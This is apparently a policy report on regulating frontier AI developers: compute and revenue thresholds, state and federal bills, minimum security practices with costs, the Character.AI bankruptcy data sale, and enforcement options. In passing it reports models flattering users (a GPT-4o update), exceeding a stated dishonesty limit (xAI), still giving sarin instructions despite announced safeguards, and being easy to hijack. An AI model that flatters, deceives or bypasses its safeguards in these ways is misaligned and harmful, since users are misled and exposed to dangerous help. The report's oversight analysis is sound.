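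Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a simpler and harsher test in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to put it through a federal evaluation programme before release, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The bill has no revenue threshold, so a company with no sales would face the same requirement as Google.

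Anthropic has been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress, but David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, complained that it would cover start-ups.

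That objection depends on what kind of start-up he means. If one AI chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. A ten-person company that adapts open-weight models for dentists will never spend close to that, so a bill with the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not cover it. A two-year-old company with billions from investors is also a start-up, but it is much harder to see why it should be exempt. The objection is stronger if a bill's thresholds are low, or if officials can lower them with little warning.

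Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September 2026, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to start again. A developer planning for 2027 should prepare for the state laws and treat the federal proposals as a guide to what may come later.

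### One company under every law

A hypothetical developer based in California has 300 employees and sells its models in New York, Illinois and the EU. In 2026 it trains a model using 6 × 10²⁵ operations, releases it and earns $80 million. It has raised $4 billion from investors. In January 2027 it starts training a second model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations, releases it on 1 May and earns $700 million that year.

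| Law or bill | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No duties | Basic transparency report; incident reports in 15 days; no fines | Framework, risk summaries and fines |
| New York | Not yet in force | Basic transparency report; incident reports in 72 hours; no fines for breaches | Framework, registration and fines |
| Illinois | Not yet in force | Same as New York | Framework, registration, fines and, from 31 March, an audit duty |
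| European Union | All four systemic-risk duties, perhaps in simplified form | All four duties | All four duties |
| FRONTIER Act, if passed | No duties | Covered, with duties that depend on its size | Covered, with duties that depend on its size |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, if passed | No duties | Federal evaluation before release | Federal evaluation before each release |

In 2026 the company has no obligations under California's law, although its model is at six times the European threshold. It is too large to count as a small or medium-sized company in the EU, but with 300 staff and $80 million in turnover it could be a small mid-cap. It will outgrow that category as its sales and staff increase.

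The entries for 2027 show the problem with using the previous year's revenue. The company sells a model above the American threshold for eight months and earns well over $500 million in the year without having to publish a framework, because California, New York and Illinois all use its 2026 revenue, which was $80 million. The full duties begin on 1 January 2028. If the company began selling a third model in December 2027, the heavier reporting rules would not apply to that launch either.

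Annual totals understate how large the company has become by then. If its sales grow at a steady percentage rate through 2026 and 2027, they reach an annual pace of $500 million in early June 2027 and about $1.7 billion by the end of December. A test based on the current pace of sales would apply to the company seven months earlier than the present test does.

California's original $100 million threshold would not have helped, because $80 million is also below that. The delay comes from the look-back and is longest for the fastest-growing companies, which are the ones an inspector would most want to visit.

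A developer that sells nothing can remain outside the heavier rules indefinitely. A company with no product, like Safe Superintelligence at the end of 2025, could train models with far more than 10²⁶ operations for years without counting as "large" under California's law, however dangerous its unreleased weights. It would have to report incidents, but not produce a framework, summaries of internal risk or a transparency report.

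Last year's revenue is a settled figure that accountants can check, and using it lets a company know on 1 January which rules apply to it for the whole year. The threshold also spares companies that can't afford a compliance department. But revenue is a poor measure of what a well-funded developer can afford. The minimum of thirteen safety staff calculated earlier would cost $5.2 million a year at $400,000 each, which is 6.5% of this company's 2026 revenue but 0.13% of the money it has raised.

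### Whether computation still marks the frontier

Lawmakers chose computation because a developer can estimate it before training starts and because, for several years, the most capable models were also the ones that used the most. The second reason is now much weaker. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

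Anthropic needs only one model above the threshold to be a frontier developer in California, but its duties apply to individual models. The law requires a transparency report for a "frontier model" and a framework covering the company's "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California could therefore have no power to demand a report on one of the most capable models in the world if it was trained with less compute. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but a new developer with an equally efficient model and less interest in safety would not have to publish a report on it.

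Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that more efficient methods could put riskier models below the law's computing threshold, and noted that the threshold would not capture DeepSeek's latest models. American government tests had found those models far easier to hijack than comparable ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two thirds every year, and a model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025, an equally capable model would take about 7 × 10²⁵ in 2026 and 2 × 10²⁵ in 2027. The 2026 model would already fall outside the law, though it would be just as dangerous.

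Outsiders also can't measure the figure reliably. CSIS relied on estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked three models above 10²⁶ (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Kaplan says public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. A regulator that depends on such estimates may spend its time on companies the law doesn't cover, while a developer just over the threshold can stay quiet and may never be checked. The remedy is to require developers to report their totals in confidence, as Europe does through its two-week notification rule.

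Computation is still a useful measure. Kaplan himself calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and no company passes 10²⁵ operations by accident. A threshold is better for choosing which developers to examine than for deciding which models are safe to ignore. By Epoch's count, lowering the American threshold to 10²⁵ would have raised the number of covered models from three to about eighteen, still few enough for a regulator to examine each one. DeepSeek's V3 would still have fallen below the threshold, so regulators also need a power like the Commission's to designate smaller models.

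### Regulating the company instead of the model

Lawmakers could also base the threshold on the company. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) and suggest triggers such as a developer's yearly spending on AI research and development. They say many of the risks come from how a company operates as a whole rather than from the properties of one model. That fits most of the inspection described in earlier sections, because a shared password, a missing access list or a safety lead with no authority endangers every model a developer has, including the ones below 10²⁶.

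*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which shaped SB 53, was more sceptical. It advised against relying on general features of a developer, such as headcount, because a small company can build a powerful model. It considered training computation the most attractive measure of cost, but best combined with other measures. Using spending on AI research partly avoids the problem with headcount, since a company with few employees can still spend heavily on computing.

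Some proposals use spending to decide which developers to cover. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, which is not close to passing, would cover a developer that spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million across its models in the previous twelve months. Anthropic's 2025 proposal for a transparency law offered as example cut-offs about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending.

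| Test | When it first covers the hypothetical company |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ operations | 2026, with its first model |
| $100 million on computing in twelve months, as in Michigan | Probably 2026 |
| $1 billion a year on research or capital | 2026 or 2027, depending on how fast it spends its $4 billion |
| More than 10²⁶ operations | January 2027, when its second training run starts |
| Sales at an annual pace of $500 million | June 2027 |
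| $100 million in revenue in the previous year | January 2028 |
| $500 million in revenue in the previous year | January 2028 |

At the chip price assumed above, computing for the final training run of its first model costs about $83 million. Failed experiments and smaller trial models would very likely bring the total above Michigan's $100 million threshold.

A spending test has weaknesses. A private company's research budget is usually secret, and accountants can disagree about what belongs in it. The definition would have to exclude research unrelated to AI, or a drug company with a small AI team could qualify. An efficient developer might also build a dangerous model while spending less than $1 billion, so a spending test alone would have the same fault as the computing threshold.

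These weaknesses matter less if a developer can qualify under any one of several tests. California's heavier duties apply only to developers that exceed both the computing and the revenue thresholds. If a developer above the computing threshold also counted as large once it had spent $1 billion in a year, the hypothetical company could be required to have a framework in 2027, before it released its second model. The law would also cover a laboratory that spent that much but had no sales. Small companies that adapt other people's models would remain exempt, which answers much of Sacks's objection.

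California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to make its first recommendations on these definitions. The law requires it to prefer tests that a company can apply before it starts training and that outsiders can verify. A company knows its previous year's revenue before it starts training, and outsiders can verify the figure if the company publishes its accounts. But the department must also consider whether the definition of a large developer reaches "well-resourced" companies, and a company with $4 billion from investors is clearly well-resourced, whatever its revenue.

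## Choosing minimum practices and phasing them in

Once a threshold determines which developers a law covers, the regulator has to choose what to require of them. A full inspection covers far more than a young company can build in its first year. A board or large customer faces the same choice when it writes security conditions into a contract.

### A test for each practice

A practice belongs on the minimum list if it meets three conditions:

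- It would have prevented a known failure at an AI company, or shortened one.
- A company of about 100 people can do it.
- An outsider can verify it without relying on the company's word.

This test rules out some popular ideas. A company of 100 people can't reach RAND's SL4, the security level meant to stop leading state hacking groups. A promise to pause development if a model becomes too dangerous can't be verified until that happens, and four leading developers have already weakened or dropped theirs.

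### Applying the test to nine practices

**Named officers.** One person should answer for security and another for safety. xAI would probably have cancelled its leaked key much sooner if its staff had known which officer to forward GitGuardian's first warning to. The safety officer should be able to delay a release and should not also run research, as Jimmy Ba did at xAI. An inspector can check this practice by asking a few engineers who the officers are.

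**Strong sign-in and scanning** easily meet all three conditions. Scanning code for secrets could have caught both leaked xAI keys if it had covered personal accounts and contractors. A daily scan of DeepSeek's own internet addresses would have found its open database.

**Limited and logged access to weights.** The rule should also forbid giving anyone outside the company a complete copy of unreleased weights without the security officer's written approval, because logs alone would not have prevented the LLaMA and "Miqu" leaks.

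In **an outside penetration test**, a company pays specialists to break into its systems and report how they did it. Wiz needed only minutes to find DeepSeek's database, so a paid tester would very likely have found it too. The test should include connections to suppliers' software, because Cathedral got into Anthropic that way, but the suppliers have to agree to it.

A **rehearsed incident plan** that names who warns customers and who may switch off a feature would probably have shortened Fireworks' delay in warning Uber and xAI's delay in restricting Grok's image editing. An inspector can test the plan with the weekend phone call described earlier.

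Even a brief dangerous-capability test would have shown that Grok 4 still gave instructions for making sarin after xAI announced its safeguards. Such testing is expensive, though, because covering four areas of risk takes about eight people. A company of 100 could employ four testers for two of the areas and pay outside groups to cover the others.

**A published framework** strictly fails the first condition, since xAI's framework did not stop the company from exceeding its own limit on dishonesty. But outsiders could prove the breach only because the limit was public. So a short framework with a few numerical limits is worth requiring, as long as nobody treats it as protection in itself.

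**A protected channel for staff concerns.** The evidence for this practice is weak, because no court has tested Devin Kim's claim against xAI, and OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users even though testers had voiced doubts. A channel costs little, so it should still be a minimum practice. It should lead to a board member who has no part in the launch.

**A wind-down plan** sets out what happens to user data and model weights if the company fails. The main reason to include one is the bankruptcy of Character.AI, described below.

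### Triggers, evidence and costs

The table lists the practices in the order they should begin. Its costs are illustrative and assume a company of 100 people at $400,000 per employee per year. A regulator could define a large training run as one that uses more than 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold. A run of that size costs about $14 million at the chip prices assumed earlier.

| Practice | Trigger | Evidence to ask for | First-year cost | What the law already demands |
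|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security officer and safety officer | First large training run | Job descriptions; records of decisions they delayed | $800,000 | EU Code: assigned responsibilities |
| Strong sign-in and scanning | First large training run | Dated scan results; a key replaced while the inspector watches | $110,000 | EU: cybersecurity in general terms |
| Limited, logged access to weights | First large training run | Access list exported on the spot; list of outside copies | $200,000 | EU: cybersecurity; California: large developers describe their protection |
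| Rehearsed incident plan | First large training run | Weekend exercise; reports on past incidents | $60,000 | EU and three states: incident reports, but no rehearsal |
| Staff channel | First large training run | A test message; exit agreements | $20,000 | California: no retaliation against safety staff |
| Dangerous-capability tests | First internal use, then in full before release | Raw results with dates; names of outside testers | $2.2 million | EU: model evaluation; California: large developers describe their tests |
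| Outside penetration test | First release | The tester's full report; repair dates | $100,000 | Not named in the state laws; may fall under the EU cybersecurity duty |
| Published framework | First release | The document and all earlier versions | $150,000 | Three states: large developers; EU Code: sent to the AI Office |
| Wind-down plan | One million accounts or $10 million in revenue | Data inventory; a trial deletion; proof of the reserve | $85,000, plus $300,000 in reserve | Not in the AI laws discussed earlier |

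The total is about $3.7 million, or 9% of the company's staff spending. Testing accounts for nearly three fifths of that, and everything else costs about $1.5 million. The company should repeat the access review, penetration test and incident rehearsal whenever its staff, computing power or number of users doubles. The part of the wind-down plan that covers model weights should take effect at the first large training run, because a company can go bankrupt while holding a dangerous model even if it has no customers yet.

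The American state laws leave most of this list to the discretion of developers that don't yet count as large. Europe demands more, but in general terms. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) quotes the Code of Practice, whose signatories promise "adequate cybersecurity protection" for their models and physical infrastructure. A regulator could reasonably decide that adequate protection must include secret scanning, but the quoted wording doesn't explicitly require it. The Code is more specific about responsibility. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) quotes a measure under which companies define, assign and document who oversees, owns and monitors each kind of risk.

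### What happened to users' chats at Character.AI

Character.AI, founded by former Google researchers in 2021 (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*), let people create and talk to chatbots with distinct personalities. It was a consumer company, not a frontier developer, but it had grown quickly and held a huge store of private conversations. Families had sued it, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its chatbots.

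Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company owed more than $50 million and attributed its collapse to high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Disney offered $20 million to license some of the company's technology. The company put the rest up for sale, including the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

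In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone who acquired Character.AI's platform and its data. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the 48-page standard contract the company filed on 5 November contained none of them. On 14 November, the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as its initial bidder, at $10 million in cash.

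That bidder had existed for one day, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). Character.AI asked the court to keep its financial backer's name confidential. The proposed agreement did not restrict how the buyer could use or resell the conversations. A buyer also would not have had to honour users' requests to delete their data, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026).

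Forty-two attorneys general objected, asking the court to reject the terms or at least keep children's conversations and other sensitive information out of any sale. The auction took place on 1 December. The next day, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs as the winner, with a bid of over $32 million. Of that, $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

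Under the final terms, the buyer does not get the accounts or data of users under 18. The states' objection may have led to this exclusion, though the company doesn't say so. The states had objected to the sale of chats that people wrote as minors, and the exclusion appears to miss some of these. Someone who confided in a chatbot at 16 may now be 19, with an adult account that goes to the buyer.

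Character.AI says it is not selling data to a data buyer, and that the conversations have to move so people can keep using their accounts, which many users probably want to do. The company also says the buyer is committed to high privacy standards, but users would be safer with a duty that a court can enforce.

The auction came only 50 days after the bankruptcy filing, too little time to start working out what data a company holds and what it has promised people. A wind-down plan settles these points while the company is healthy. It should list where the company keeps personal data, require any buyer to accept the existing privacy promises, and give users time to download or delete their conversations before a sale. Routinely deleting old chats helps more than any of these measures, because a bankrupt company can't sell data it no longer has. The $300,000 reserve would pay three people for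 three months to guard the systems and carry out the plan.

A frontier developer would also need rules for its weights. According to *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026), Character.AI's models and training data were for sale along with the conversations. If a frontier developer's creditors sold a dangerous model to a day-old company with a secret backer, the buyer would get the weights without having to steal them. The plan should allow a sale only to a buyer whose security meets the level the model requires, and should otherwise require the company to destroy the weights.

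A bankruptcy court might not follow such a plan, because it also has to consider creditors who want the highest price. This is a good reason to put the main terms into law. Restrictions need not ruin a sale. Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025) reports that the winning bidders for the genetic-testing company agreed to new limits while offering $305 million.

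### How a template lowers the cost

A small company can adapt its framework from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, which is written as if by an imaginary developer and is in the public domain. The November 2025 edition draws mainly on the EU Code and marks the passages that come from California's law, so a company can see which obligation each part is meant to meet.

In the example, the developer runs light tests each time the computation behind a model doubles, before new teams get access, and before the model gets new tools. It does a full assessment before release, and at least every six months for the most capable model on sale, with a few exceptions.

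It also bases the required security on a model's abilities. If a model can solve half of a set of hacking problems that take a typical expert eight hours, the developer needs SL3, RAND's level for stopping crime syndicates and insiders. If the problems take forty hours, the developer needs SL4. Either level has to be in place before the company begins developing the model.

A particularly useful clause for new entrants requires strict security only for models at least as capable as one that anybody can download, because guarding a weaker model brings little public benefit.

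Developers further behind can start with METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. It relies on inexpensive benchmarks, such as multiple-choice questions about laboratory work, and switches to fuller tests once a model scores above a set limit. It also provides for a named person in charge, anonymous reporting by staff and a yearly outside audit. The reference scores come from models released in 2024, so a new model near the frontier would probably exceed any limit based on them and go straight to the fuller tests, as it should. Raising the limits to avoid this would defeat their purpose.

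Suppose a policy specialist who costs $400,000 a year would need nine months to write a framework from scratch but only three with a template. The template would save $200,000. It wouldn't reduce the $2.2 million for testing, because somebody still has to run the tests.

METR's *Published company policies* describes these drafts as illustrative only, and METR doesn't believe that its longer example reduces risks to acceptable levels. The example commits the developer to verifying that testers can't find a general way around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons in thousands of hours of attacks. Two thousand hours is about a year's work for one person, so a company should check that it has enough testers before it adopts that commitment, especially if California could fine it for breaking its framework. An inspector should check for careless copying by looking for leftover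 placeholders, such as METR's note that the developer should justify its choice of testing points.

### Ways to enforce the list

**Law** is the only method that can bind every developer in a market, including those that sell nothing. But it is slow, and its terms need exact definitions. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, Khan (2026) cites a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, officials had not settled which incidents companies must report. It is much easier to write a rule that depends on whether a company has replaced a leaked key than one that depends on whether an incident is critical.

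**Licences** let a regulator act before any harm occurs, as bank regulators do with new banks. Developers disagree about how much power the regulator should have. Under OpenAI's proposal of June 2026, a federal body would evaluate each model before release but could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, would have let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

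A licence is useful only if competent inspectors assess the applicants. Khan notes that private assessors for this work hardly exist yet and suggests that, with roughly five frontier laboratories, a government team could be faster and more independent. His suggestion seems right for the tests and for weight security. Requiring a licence for the other practices would add delay without much benefit, since an inspector can check them at any time.

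**Cloud providers** could act soonest. At the speed assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁵ operations needs about 3,200 chips for three months, and any provider would notice a customer that large. Before renting out the chips, the provider could ask for the names of the two officers, a clean secret scan and a list of people with access to the weights. But providers lose money by turning customers away, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon build AI models themselves, so they would be inspecting their own competitors. The conditions would be fairer if a regulator wrote them and an independent inspector checked that developers met them. Developers that own their data centres, as xAI and Meta do, would need a different rule.

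**Public procurement** requires no new powers over companies, because a government can refuse to buy from a developer that doesn't meet its conditions. OpenAI's proposal includes such a condition. It would influence developers that want government contracts, but not those that sell only to consumers or have no product.

**Insurance** is the weakest of the five for now. Insurers set prices from records of past losses, which they lack here because there are too few frontier developers and no confirmed thefts of weights. They know more about ordinary data breaches, so they could sensibly require strong sign-in and a rehearsed incident plan. A developer has little reason to insure against larger harms unless the courts can make it pay for them. Khan observes that OpenAI's proposal supports liability for severe harm but leaves the standard to Congress.

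The best arrangement is probably a short law that lists the minimum practices, with cloud contracts as an early check. Governments can use procurement while the law is still being debated.

### Objections to requirements on new entrants

Established companies may benefit if every newcomer has to pay for compliance. Khan compares audits and tests before release to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the frontier, and says the effect depends on where the threshold is and who pays.

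The figures above support that concern in part. The full list costs under 3% of a $140 million training run, but more than a quarter of a $14 million one. A regulator could let developers training below 10²⁶ operations use inexpensive benchmarks until the results justify further testing. With one tester instead of the full programme, the first-year cost falls to about $1.9 million, or 14% of the smaller run. That is still a large share, and a government that wants more competition could pay for the outside tests itself. The list should also apply to established developers, because several of the failures behind it were theirs and a rule for newcomers alone would give established developers a competitive advantage.

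Critics of existing laws make almost the opposite complaint, that companies can satisfy the rules with documents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a company could comply with California's law while writing, in effect, that it does almost nothing about a risk. It could also drop a promise by publishing a new version of the document. The Future of Life Institute noted that Europe leads in regulating AI safety, but its top AI company, Mistral, came last in the July index.

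Mistral's result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Institute stopped collecting evidence two months before the European Commission could enforce its rules. The general complaint is still valid, which is why most of the evidence in the table comes from live checks. An inspector who watches an engineer replace a key can see that the company is able to do it, which a policy document can't prove. Where documents are unavoidable, Khan recommends that developers file an unredacted copy with the regulator so that somebody can check what the public version omits. A list of minimum practices can make some kinds of carelessness harder to hide, but it can't make a company careful.

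A developer might also move abroad to avoid the minimum practices. This would achieve little against rules like Europe's, which apply to any model sold there, because the company would still want European customers. Moving would also be expensive, and because skilled researchers are scarce, losing ten of a hundred employees would disrupt the company more than the minimum practices would. Moving is a more serious concern when a developer trains models but sells nothing. It could move its weights to a country with no security rules, and only an agreement between governments would address that.

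Open-weight models are the hardest problem for regulators, who cannot recall weights that a foreign company has already published. They can still require developers in their jurisdiction to test models before release. METR's example goes further and rules out open release of a model that could help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons. Regulators can also set conditions for companies that host foreign open models commercially, but those conditions would not stop a criminal from running the same models on a rented server.

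Security rules for weights do the most good when a model is more capable than the best open-weight model. Anyone can download Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, so requiring a start-up to guard a model that is worse at hacking would mainly protect the start-up's investment and do little for anyone else. The start-up would still need to protect its users' conversations and its training systems, so most of the listed practices remain worthwhile.

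### An 18-month schedule for a developer with 150 staff

This schedule is for the 150-person company from the earlier example, which expects to finish its first near-frontier model in a year. Training starts at the end of month 4 and takes eight months.

| Months | What the company does | What the board should see |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Names both officers; gives everyone two security keys; starts scanning; closes old accounts; opens the staff channel | Leaked keys found, and the dates on which staff cancelled them |
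| 3–4 | Deletes weights from laptops; writes and rehearses the incident plan; agrees security terms with its cloud provider; books outside testers | A full list of weight copies and of people with access |
| 5–8 | Trains the model; hires four testers; starts building software that lets researchers use weights without copying them | Results of light tests, including one at the halfway point |
| 9–10 | Reaches SL2; finishes the restricted software; tests the model before other teams use it | An outside reviewer's confirmation of SL2 |
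| 11–12 | Finishes training; commissions a penetration test; adapts METR's example framework | The tester's report, with a date for each repair |
| 13–14 | Completes all capability tests; publishes the framework; finishes the wind-down plan; releases the model | A safety sign-off dated before the announcement |
| 15–18 | Repeats the access review, penetration test and rehearsal if staff or users have doubled; continues towards SL3 | The time needed to notice a staged theft |

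The wind-down plan comes before the release because a popular chatbot can gain a million accounts within days. The company books outside testers in month 3 because they are scarce.

METR's rule of testing at each doubling of computation needs an addition here. If the company uses computing power at a steady rate and first tests the model after a sixteenth of the run, the later tests come at an eighth, a quarter, a half and the end. Four of the five tests fall in the first four months of the run, and the fifth comes only when training is over. Another test at the three-quarter point, at the end of month 10, would close most of that gap.

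The halfway test might indicate that the finished model will be able to give serious help with biological weapons. Under METR's example, the company should then have reached SL3 before training began, but it can't get there until month 18 at the earliest. Waiting ten months might ruin the company, while carrying on would leave a dangerous model poorly protected. The board should decide in month 1 what it will do in that case, before it has spent most of the money. One option is to pause until the restricted software is ready in month 10, cut direct access to the weights from sixty people to ten, and hold back the release until the company reaches SL3. That falls short of METR's example, but it removes the largest weakness first.

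The schedule costs about $6 million over 18 months, compared with $90 million for all staff. The largest items are four extra security staff ($1.9 million), four testers ($1.6 million), the restricted software ($800,000), outside capability tests ($600,000) and the safety officer (just under $600,000). Reaching SL3 would add the costs worked out earlier.

Hiring will probably take longer than planned. If the company has no safety officer by month 4, the board can temporarily give the job to a senior researcher, provided that person gives up any responsibility for finishing the model. The company should delay the training run until someone on staff can replace a leaked key within a day.
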